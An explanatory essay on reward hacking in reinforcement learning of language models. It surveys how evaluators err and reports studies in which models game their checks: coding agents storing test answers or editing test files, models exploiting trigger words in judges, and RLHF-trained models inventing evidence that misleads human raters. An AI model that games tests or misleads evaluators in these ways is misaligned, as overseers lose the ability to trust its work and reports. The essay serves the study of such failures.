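# When AI systems gain by exploiting evaluators' blind spots, and when honest behaviour pays better

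## Training on judgements that can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers use this method to turn language models, which start out as predictors of text, into assistants that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer.

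The evaluator may be a person, a test program or another AI system, and all of these sometimes mistakenly give bad work a high score. Researchers call it reward hacking, or specification gaming, when a system scores well in a way that its designers neither intended nor want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes some early cases from simulations. A boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups and never finished the race. A robot claw hovered in front of a ball, and the person watching thought it had grabbed the ball. When today's coding assistants reward hack, they usually write programs that pass the tests without doing the job.

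### The training loop

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reduces the training loop to a short cycle. The model produces several answers to each of many questions. The algorithm then changes the model's internal numbers to make the answers that the evaluator marked correct slightly more probable. The cycle repeats, often with the same questions. Over many cycles, this changes the policy, which is the model's behaviour described as a probability for each possible output.

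How big a step does each answer get? One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares every answer with the others that the model gave to the same question. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty evaluators, give the rule, which (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) is:

advantage = (score of this answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

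Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If every answer in the group scores the same, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Every word of an answer shares the same advantage, so if a high-scoring answer includes a statement about the model's own work, that statement becomes more probable too, whether or not it is true. Gupta and Joshi remark that GRPO amplifies whatever the evaluator accepts, including what it accepts by mistake.

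### Four kinds of evaluator

People can rate an answer or pick the better of two, but their time is expensive and a training run needs far more scores than they can supply. Developers therefore often collect a sample of human choices and use it to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer a person would prefer and gives its prediction as a single number. A reward model is cheap to run, but it applies whatever patterns it has learned, including unwanted ones. Rogero retells a case from OpenAI, which had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" persona. The reward model happened to score outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than comparable outputs that did not, so several versions of ChatGPT started mentioning goblins.

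Test programs check for a definite result, either by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with a key or by running submitted code on prepared inputs. DeepSeek relied on such checks to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs. Test programs also have gaps, because they cover only what their writers thought to include.

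An AI judge is a language model that grades an output, sometimes against a list of criteria. It can assess essays or the look of a web page, which are hard to check with a test program. But Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the score inherits the judge's blind spots and biases. Some of these are crude. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved an answer containing only a colon.

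None of the four is good at everything. *The Verification Horizon*, by the developers of the Qwen models (Qwen Team, 2026), sets three requirements for an evaluator: it should be practical to use at scale, reflect what users actually want, and hold up when a stronger model trains against it. Tests scale easily and are fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what users want. AI judges cover more but are easier to exploit. Expert reviewers do well on both coverage and resistance to exploitation, but there are never enough of them.

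### Intended reward and proxy reward

The intended reward is the score the designers would give an output if they knew everything about it. Nobody can compute this score during training, so the algorithm uses only the proxy reward, which is the score the evaluator actually gives.

An evaluator's scores can be wrong without harming training. If an evaluator gives every answer in a group ten points too many, the group's average also rises by ten, and the advantages don't change. Errors do harm when they put answers in the wrong order, which is why Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the ranking the designers would give.

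### A coding task with five tests

Suppose a model must write a function that sorts a list of dates in assorted formats from earliest to latest. Five tests grade the function, each comparing its output for one list with an expected answer. A submission scores 1 if it passes all five tests and 0 otherwise. The model can read the test file while it works.

Here are four things it might submit:

- An honest solution. The function converts every date to a common form, sorts them, and passes.
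- An honest failure. The function takes the same approach but mishandles two-digit years, and one test fails.
- A program that passes without solving the task. It looks up whether the incoming list is one of the five in the test file and, if so, returns the stored answer. Any other list comes back unsorted.
- An admission. The function is as incomplete as the honest failure, but a note says so: two-digit years do not work, and the task is not solved.

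Programs with stored answers are familiar in practice. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) caught commercial coding agents cheating on *EvilGenie*, their benchmark of programming problems on which an agent (a model that works through a task step by step, with tools) can easily store the test answers or edit the test files.

| | Tests approve (score 1) | Tests reject (score 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Good:** the function sorts dates | Honest solution | Correct function that fails a faulty test (false negative) |
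| **Bad:** the function does not sort dates | Program with five stored answers (false positive) | Honest failure; admission |

A false positive is a bad output that the evaluator approves, and a false negative is a good output that the evaluator rejects. In this example, false negatives occur only when the tests contain an error. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) deliberately introduced such errors by giving AI agents programming problems in which one expected value in the test file was wrong, so that every correct solution failed a test. The instructions forbade the agents to bypass tests and told them to write ABORT, with an explanation, if they could not complete the task as specified. Honest agents either submitted a correct program that failed the faulty test or wrote ABORT, while cheating agents made the faulty test pass.

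Two rates summarise how often an evaluator errs. The false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it approves, and the false negative rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. Neither tells anyone directly how far to trust an approval. Say a model submits 100 functions, of which 40 are good and 60 bad, to tests with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 5%. The tests approve 38 good functions and 6 bad ones, so about one approval in seven is a mistake. Now give the model a harder task, on which only 2 functions in 100 are good. The same tests approve about 2 good functions and 10 bad ones, and roughly five approvals in six are mistakes. (These figures are only for illustration; real evaluators vary enormously.)

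The admission is harder to place in the table. It is a bad date-sorting function, so the tests are right to reject it, but it is also a true report, and most designers would rank it above a silent failure and well above the stored answers. The tests give 0 to both the admission and the silent failure, and 1 to the stored answers. In the experiments with planted errors, the instructions asked for ABORT in just this situation, so an admission is plainly a good output, and a grader that only ran the tests would produce a false negative by scoring it 0. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that deciding what the intended reward covers is already a choice.

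One remedy is to score the report separately from the work, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends. When a single score covers both, admitting that work is incomplete can lower the score rather than just earn no credit. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that evaluators rate a report that discloses partial work below one that claims the work is complete, in which case training would penalise disclosure.

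Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the date task, producing two honest solutions, one program with stored answers, four honest failures and one admission. Three of the eight score 1, so the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The two honest solutions and the program with stored answers each get an advantage of about +1.29, while the admission and the failures each get −0.77. Now suppose the task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, and only the program with stored answers scores 1. Its advantage rises to about +2.65, and it is the only attempt with a positive advantage. Some versions of the algorithm skip the division by the standard deviation, which makes the rise smaller (from 0.63 to 0.88) but does not remove it.

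### Exploits, accidents and honest work

A blind spot is a class of bad outputs that an evaluator systematically approves. For the five tests, it contains every function that is right on the five lists but wrong elsewhere. An exploit is behaviour that earns reward because it falls in a blind spot. The weakness may be in the scoring rule, as with the stored answers, or in the environment, as when an agent can alter the test file or look up the published solution. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates these cases because developers have to change what they reward in the first and close off the environment in the second. It also acknowledges that the distinction is fuzzy, since the scoring rule and environment together define the task.

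Code with honest mistakes can also pass tests. For example, a function might sort dates correctly except for those before 1900, and pass five tests that include no date that old. It belongs in the same cell of the table as the program with stored answers, because both are wrong and both pass, but the function passes by actually sorting the dates. If a test with older dates is added, the function needs only one corrected line to earn its reward again, while the program with stored answers has nothing worth correcting and can only store a sixth answer.

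Real cases vary in how clearly they are exploits. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) compared reference fixes with code changes that had passed their tests and gone into a model's training data. One change made an exception for the exact item that the test checked, and another recognised the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table. Both are clearly exploits. A third loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have loaded, which may just be unfinished work.

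Researchers do not agree on how much of this to call reward hacking. Rajan defines an exploit as any change that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference fix, a definition with the advantage that a computer can check it. The Qwen Team reserves "reward hacking" for active exploitation and treats approvals that result from thin tests as ordinary false positives. *SpecBench* (2026) uses a broader definition. It measures reward hacking by comparing results on the tests that serve as the proxy with results on held-out tests that represent the real goal, and most of what it catches is large software whose parts work separately but fail together, without any tampering. For measurement, NIST, the US standards agency, disregards the model's intention and considers only whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent. The narrower sense of "exploit" is the useful one for studying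 incentives, because a model can reuse the trick of storing answers from one task to the next, while a slip over dates before 1900 is rewarded only where no test covers them. Even so, a slip can become an exploit. If the tests never cover unusual inputs, habitually ignoring them saves effort without lowering the reward, and nothing in training discourages the habit.

Honest behaviour means attempting the task as the designers intended and reporting truthfully what was done and what remains uncertain. Assessable behaviour is behaviour whose quality the evaluator judges correctly and consistently. Behaviour often has one of these properties without the other. Gupta and Joshi mention answer checkers that compare text character by character, so that "0.5" can count as wrong when the key has "1/2". A model that writes "0.5" is behaving honestly, but its behaviour is not assessable by that checker.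 Writing "1/2" would be just as honest and would be rewarded.

### What it means for a model to gain

A model "gains" from an exploit, or honesty "pays", when that behaviour earns more proxy reward than the alternatives, so the training algorithm makes it more likely. The model doesn't have to want reward or know that a score exists.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI systems, uses the example of a coding agent that earns reward from both tests and a reward model. Any pattern inside the agent gains influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. A model might submit the program with stored answers because it pursues reward for its own sake, because it cares about passing tests, or because it merely has a habit of copying expected values into its code. All three models get the same score, so training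 reinforces them equally. The essay adds that training can strengthen only what the model actually tries, and that many models probably finish training without ever finding exploits that would have earned reward.

The question is when a model earns more by behaving in ways that its evaluator predictably misjudges, and when it does better by working honestly, in ways that the evaluator can judge correctly.

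## Random errors and errors a model can learn to trigger

A model can exploit an evaluator's mistakes only if it can make them happen. Two test systems for the date-sorting task might each approve 10% of the bad functions a model submits. In the first, a software fault turns a random tenth of all failures into passes. The second passes every function with stored answers and fails every other bad function, and a tenth of the model's bad functions happen to have stored answers. The model can't raise a bad function's 10% chance of passing the first system by writing it differently, but it can pass the second every time by storing the answers.

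The software fault produces random errors, which depend on nothing about an output except whether it is right or wrong. Approving stored answers is a systematic error, because it depends on a recognisable feature of the output. An error is also systematic if it depends on a feature of the task, as when a test suite is wrong about one problem every time and right about all the others. These two kinds of error affect training so differently that an evaluator's overall error rate is a poor guide to what a model will learn from that evaluator.

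### Youden's index

Take an evaluator that scores 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and makes only random errors. A good output earns 1 unless the evaluator wrongly rejects it, so its average score is 1 minus the false negative rate. A bad output earns 1 only when the evaluator wrongly approves it, so its average score is the false positive rate. The gap between them is:

J = 1 − false negative rate − false positive rate

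In statistics, J is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that approves good and bad outputs equally often, which is no better than guessing. If J is negative, the evaluator approves bad outputs more often than good ones.

A perfect evaluator would score good outputs 1 and bad ones 0, a gap of 1, so random errors shrink the true gap to J times its size. Gupta and Joshi put this in one line:

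average proxy reward = false positive rate + J × intended reward

The false positive rate is the same for every output, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average, leaving the intended reward scaled by J. This assumes that every bad output has the same chance of being accepted and every good output has the same chance of being rejected.

The tests in the earlier example, with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 5%, have a J of 0.85. On the hard task, where only 2 functions in 100 were good, about five approvals in six went to bad functions because there were so many of them. Training still favours good functions, because a good function scores 0.95 on average and a bad one 0.10. The average over all functions is 0.117 and the standard deviation is about 0.32, so in a large group the average advantage is about +2.59 for a good function and −0.05 for a bad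 one. With perfect tests, the difference between the two advantages would be about 7.1 instead of 2.6, so the errors slow learning but don't reverse its direction.

### What random errors do over a training run

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where this leads if training continues. Let p be the probability that the model produces a bad output for some problem, and σ the standard deviation of the scores. In their simplest model, with only "good" and "bad" outputs, p changes at this rate:

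rate of change of p = −(learning rate) × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²

J ÷ σ is the difference in average advantage between good and bad outputs (0.85 ÷ 0.32 in the example above). The factor p(1 − p) appears once because the model learns by comparing good outputs with bad ones, and there is little to compare when nearly all its outputs are of one kind. It appears a second time because a given change in the model's internal scores barely changes a probability that is already close to 0 or 1.

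Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether bad outputs become more or less common. If J is positive, bad outputs die out. If it is negative, they take over. If it is zero, the model drifts without being pushed either way. As long as J stays above zero, random errors change how fast the model learns (the "rate" of the title) but not where it ends up (the "fate"). Rad and colleagues estimate that an evaluator with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one. The exception is a model that never produces a good output, because training then has nothing to strengthen, however accurate the evaluator is.

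They tested the prediction by training a small Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs. Tests judged each program, and the experimenters then flipped the results at random, at chosen rates. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt before training. After two passes through some 10,000 training problems, it solved:

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
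|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changes at J = 0, as the formula predicts. The claim about the end point has less support, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps and nobody knows whether the noisy ones would have caught up. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly steep for an evaluator that is only slightly misleading. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the software cut off and scored 0, adding false negatives that lowered J further.

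In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. The formula accounts for this through σ. For a model that is wrong 87% of the time, J ÷ σ is about 1.56 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when they are all false positives. Approvals that are rare but always correct stand out more than approvals that are common and often wrong. For a model that is nearly always right, false negatives do more harm.

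### When an error has a trigger

J averages over everything the model currently produces, so it can hide an exploit. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at the date task. Forty are good and pass 95% of the time, 59 are ordinary failures and pass 5% of the time, and one is a program with stored answers, which always passes. The false positive rate is about 6.6% and J is about 0.88, slightly better than in the earlier example. Yet the program with stored answers earns 1, more than the 0.95 a good solution earns on average. If the model came to write stored answers whenever it failed to solve the task, the false positive rate would reach 100% and J would fall to −0.05, even with the same tests.

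Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such cases by adding errors to a perfect evaluator. They used long sums of decimal numbers because a program can check the answers exactly, which let them record both the score the model received and the score it deserved. One error made the evaluator approve any output containing the word "python", and another did the same for "Certainly". They trained two models from different families, Qwen and OLMo, for 500 steps and then tested them on new sums. Before training, Qwen got 20.6% right on the first attempt and OLMo got 16.2%.

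| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

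Systematic false negatives did little harm, since the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejections. In an extreme version, the evaluator rejected every answer written in English. Qwen began answering in Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic. OLMo learned to repeat certain words that made the language-identification program misidentify the language.

The models could learn to trigger systematic false positives. When the evaluator accepted approximate answers, it was approving nearly all answers by about step 50. From then on, the answers within most groups had identical scores, so the advantages were zero and learning stalled. In another test, the experimenters halved the range of acceptable answers so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the right one. This lowered the false positive rate at the start of training, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably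 because the one-sided range skewed their answers in that direction.

### Which triggers do damage

Rewarding "python" ruined the models, while rewarding "Certainly" only held them back. In both models, the reward strengthened the whole habit that came with the word, not just the word itself. With "Certainly", Qwen opened with the word and then did the sum properly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up output, which is a bad way to add decimals.

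Egashira and colleagues measure this using conditional advantage, their term for the average advantage of outputs that contain a trigger, calculated from the true scores. A positive value means that the trigger tends to appear with right answers, and a negative value means that it tends to appear with wrong ones. They then repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, using each as the trigger in a separate run.

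Two of the phrases had almost the same conditional advantage. "Reason step by" (−0.13) appeared in 12.8% of outputs before training, and rewarding it left the model endlessly repeating its instructions, with an accuracy of 2%. "Let me verify" (−0.14) appeared in 5.9% of outputs, and the model dropped it during training and reached 89% accuracy. A trigger that usually accompanies wrong answers has to be common enough at the start for its undeserved rewards to outweigh the rewards for correct sums. Phrases that usually accompanied right answers became more common even when they were rare at first, because training on correct work also reinforced them. With these phrases, accuracy plateaued, ending at 68% for "to the result" and 72% for "add the first".

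Gupta and Joshi summarise this as a rule that the loss of accuracy follows the trigger's conditional advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. Both factors matter, but simply multiplying them gives a wrong prediction for "let me verify". The rule would place its damage between that of the phrase that made the model collapse and that of the phrases that held accuracy at about 70%, but it did almost no damage. The sign of the conditional advantage mostly determines whether accuracy collapses or plateaus, and for harmful habits the initial frequency determines whether there is any effect.

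An evaluator can also be too unreliable to exploit. When "python" won approval only 50% of the time, the models did not adopt it and learned almost as well as with a perfect evaluator. When it won approval 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy first fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses true scores, which do not depend on how often the evaluator errs. A simpler explanation is that honest arithmetic eventually succeeds about 86% of the time, so it earns more reward than a trick that works 50% of the time and slightly more than one that works 80% of the time. This explains the final results better than the course of training, because honest attempts succeeded only about 20% of the time at the start.

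Finally, the model has to produce the trigger in the first place. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a Qwen model that had already been trained as an assistant. The model never wrote the word, and the planted error had no effect.

### A theory of accepted errors

The formula in *Rate or Fate?* covers only random errors, and Gupta and Joshi list the lack of a similar formula for exploitable errors as the largest gap in the theory. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) fill part of this gap for a simplified form of training with a fixed evaluator that never rejects good work. They find that errors make up a growing share of the approved outputs when the sum of two terms is positive.

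One term, called "hack bias", is never negative. It grows with the share of approved outputs that are already wrong, because each approval makes similar outputs more likely. The other term, "leakage", can be positive or negative. It is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. If leakage is negative enough to outweigh the hack bias, accepted errors become less common relative to correct outputs.

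The share of approved outputs that are wrong at the start can decide whether training improves correctness. In simulations where that share was 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, with an evaluator that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a right ending. The model had first learned from a mixture in which 30% of the examples were correct and 30% copied the hint. By the end of training, the evaluator approved 99.4% of the model's answers, but 2.2% were correct.

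Moya and colleagues prove that a run in which every approved output is correct and a run with many accepted errors can leave identical records of prompts, answers and scores. To tell them apart, someone has to check at least some approved answers independently. In the digit task, checking a quarter of the approved answers and correcting the training accordingly brought the model's accuracy to 95.2%.

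### Real evaluators

Models can learn to exploit an AI judge's own errors as well as errors planted by researchers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge favoured a certain kind of generic opening, and 94% of the model's outputs became a single stock phrase with no answer in it. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and the model settled on them within about 170 steps.

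Real test suites can be systematically wrong without any such result. Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short Python tasks with about three tests each, and identical models on the same tasks with about a hundred tests each. The same wrong programs pass the smaller test suites every time. These suites inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and close inspection confirmed that nearly half of the suspect passes came from programs with real bugs. On new problems, however, the models trained with the larger suites scored only 0.20 points higher.

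False positives did not become more common during training, either. The models had been making the same mistakes before training, and the approved bugs had little in common. In the largest category, Zhang found 55 wrong programs, all different. A bug that passes on one task doesn't help on the next, so training had no general habit to strengthen. Zhang limits the conclusion to short tasks, short runs and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models may well find tricks that these could not.

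### Do the studies disagree?

The titles of two papers from the spring of 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems and flipped all the test results for a problem at a set rate. With up to 20% of results flipped, the model finished within 1 percentage point of one trained on clean results, and at 30% it was about 2 points behind. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, so a loss of 3 points at 20% remains possible. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that wrong answer keys do lasting harm that improved training algorithms do not prevent.

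Plesner and colleagues generated new random errors each time the model was given a problem, so there was no pattern to learn, and they state that they did not model persistent blind spots. Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model tended to give, and their answer key rewarded the same wrong answer every time. They also explain that models in earlier work could learn from supposedly wrong answer keys because some of the answers were correct. According to an account of the study by Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm, 16% of the supposedly incorrect answers were correct. Once the researchers had removed them, training on wrong answers led to a loss of about 9% in average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, a worse result than rewarding the format of the answer alone.

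So the distinction between random and systematic errors resolves this dispute, and Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that it resolves most of the others. It also fits a further experiment by Plesner and colleagues, who replaced the tests with AI judges. The model did nearly as well with a 30-billion-parameter judge as with real tests, but with a 4-billion-parameter judge its performance peaked early and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. The experiment had only one run per judge and did not identify what the model had learned to do. The distinction also needs to be narrower, because the errors Zhang studied were systematic but did no measurable damage. The dangerous errors are those a model can trigger with a habit that carries over from task to task.

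### Results that do not fit

Some results do not fit even the narrower version. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for randomly chosen mathematics questions. Gupta and Joshi report that a Qwen model still reached 72% on a standard benchmark with 40% of questions flipped, against 76% with none. At 50%, where J is zero, it learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower progress. Nobody has fully explained this collapse, which a developer who knew only the value of J would not have expected.

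How errors are grouped also matters. If an evaluator flips every score in a group of answers to the same question, all the advantages change sign together. If this happens 10% of the time, the average push is still in the right direction, at 80% of its normal strength. Flipping the scores of individual answers at the same rate also gives a J of 0.8, but it distorts the comparison between answers to the same question. In Plesner and colleagues' Qwen runs at this rate, the best validation score was 0.891 with whole-group flips, 0.864 with flips of individual answers, and 0.854 with flips of individual test results. Most of these settings had only two runs, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

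Random errors can also change the "fate". Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages a model from straying far from its starting behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, at a mixture of good and bad outputs that depends on J. A noisier evaluator leads to a worse mixture, however long training lasts. A fixed training budget has a similar effect in practice, because a model delayed by noise has less time to improve. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with both a KL penalty and a fixed budget, in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

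A rising benchmark score does not prove that an evaluator is informative, because scores can improve even at J = 0. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects article by a contributor to the study it describes, reports that a Qwen mathematics model gained 15.8 points on a standard benchmark from rewards that ignored its answers, compared with 24.6 from correct rewards. Other popular model families did not benefit in the same way. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the model had already seen the benchmark, so they built a set of new calculations that it could not have memorised. On these, only accurate rewards produced steady gains. Other researchers point to a side effect of the training algorithm, which may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as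 open.

### The label-noise objection

Neural networks have a reputation for tolerating bad labels. An image classifier can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is still slightly more common than any single wrong one. Why, then, should biased ratings do more than slightly reduce an AI system's accuracy?

The proviso resolves much of this. Random labels are spread over all the digits, so the correct label is still the most common, just as good outputs still earn more on average when J is positive. But if the labellers mark every 7 that has a crossbar as a 1, the most common label for those images is wrong, and more data will only make the classifier more confident in it.

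Reinforcement learning adds a complication because the model produces its own training data. A classifier's mistakes don't change which images it sees next, but a language model that gets approval for a certain kind of bad answer will write more of them, and the evaluator will then approve more of them. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the related point that a wrong answer in an answer key affects training only if the model can produce an output that matches it. A key full of absurd answers would mostly waste training time, while a key that repeats the model's most common mistakes, like the one Zhu and Kang used, rewards them.

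The objection does hold for models that never come across a trigger, such as the assistant that never wrote "python". The penalty for straying from the starting model also offers some protection. Rad and colleagues calculate that, with this penalty, an evaluator with a negative J still makes the model worse than it was before training but cannot drive it to produce only bad outputs.

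## How often evaluators are wrong, and how training changes that

Before training starts, a developer can rarely say how many of an evaluator's mistakes the model will learn to trigger. The developer usually has only an error rate measured on a fixed set of outputs. Gupta and Joshi gathered many such audits, and in the five cases below researchers measured both false positives and false negatives.

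| Evaluator | What it judged | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | Mathematics answers | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as checker | The same problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | Right answers and deliberately corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak AI judge | Medical answers, against a list of criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
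| The same kind of judge | Science answers, against a list of criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

In the last two rows, the judge counts as wrong when it disagrees with a panel of stronger models, which may be wrong too.

### Answer checkers, test suites and AI judges

Answer checkers seldom approve a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. In one study in the survey, at least 99% of the mathematics answers they approved were right, yet on average they rejected 7% to 14% of the right answers. On general science questions, where a right answer can take more forms, they rejected 42% to 65%. The share of right answers accepted also depends heavily on how a checker is configured. One audit tested four configurations of popular checkers on correct answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The strictest accepted 53.8% and the most lenient 95.2%.

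Test suites mostly err by passing incorrect programs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a well-known set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, some models' success rates fell by more than a quarter. In Zhang's training experiment, the small suites approved 15.3% of the untrained model's programs that larger suites rejected, though only about half of those programs had real bugs. Rajan's audit deliberately searched for holes in the tests, using an AI attacker that could keep trying. For 28.5% of a sample of real software repair tasks, the attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed. That figure is the share of tasks with a hole the attacker could find, so it is not comparable with a false positive rate.

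Even a proof checker has a version of this weakness. Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. An audit of five collections of Lean problems produced 4,833 findings, including some statements so empty that proving them meant nothing and others that could not be proved.

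AI judges also lean towards approval, and some are very easy to trick into it. A single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o, all models from 2024. Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would.

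Whether an evaluator tends to reject right answers or approve wrong ones depends on how it checks them. An answer checker accepts only the answers on its list, so it rejects right answers that take a form nobody listed. A test suite approves any program that passes its tests, so it misses failures the tests don't cover. A judge without an answer key has to rely largely on whether the reasoning looks sound, so it can approve wrong reasoning, which often looks sound too.

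The pattern has exceptions, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what an evaluator checks and who built it. When a language model wrote new tests to close the holes in Rajan's audit, 61.9% of them wrongly rejected the reference solution. The Qwen Team reports in *The Verification Horizon* that some test suites required the output to contain the original programmer's spelling mistake, so a correct program would fail them. The AceMath reward model in the table rejected nearly two in five correct answers.

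Replacing an answer checker with a judge exchanges a fairly harmless kind of error for false positives, which are dangerous only if the model can trigger them.

### Human evaluators

The best-known measurements of how training a model changes human error come from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). People judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model against a stand-in for human judgement.

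On a reading task, the model received a two-choice question about a long passage, chose an answer and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, hired through a freelancing site, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. On a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. Evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more for correct decisions.

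Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, once against a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments and once against a general one built from users' votes on chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. A pilot study found that evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so this rule reasonably approximated what people would approve.

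| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a difference in question difficulty cannot explain the rise. Reduced effort by evaluators doesn't explain it either, because they used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators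 struggled to read. Its wrong programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote, while the untrained model's typically failed the first one.

These results became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later examined the code and found two serious problems with the reading task. The software cut each story off after about 480 tokens, so in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it.

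Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model. They gave both sides the full story and let the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the specialised reward model, the programming task or the human study. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in practice and that real reviewers have no time to check long documents either.

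The evaluators did approve well over half of the trained model's wrong answers on the reading task, but the critique changes the likely cause. Neither the model nor its reward model could tell which answer was right, so the model could earn more reward only by being more persuasive. Once both had the story, it could earn more reward by being right. The programming result is more reliable. The software also truncated about 30% of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

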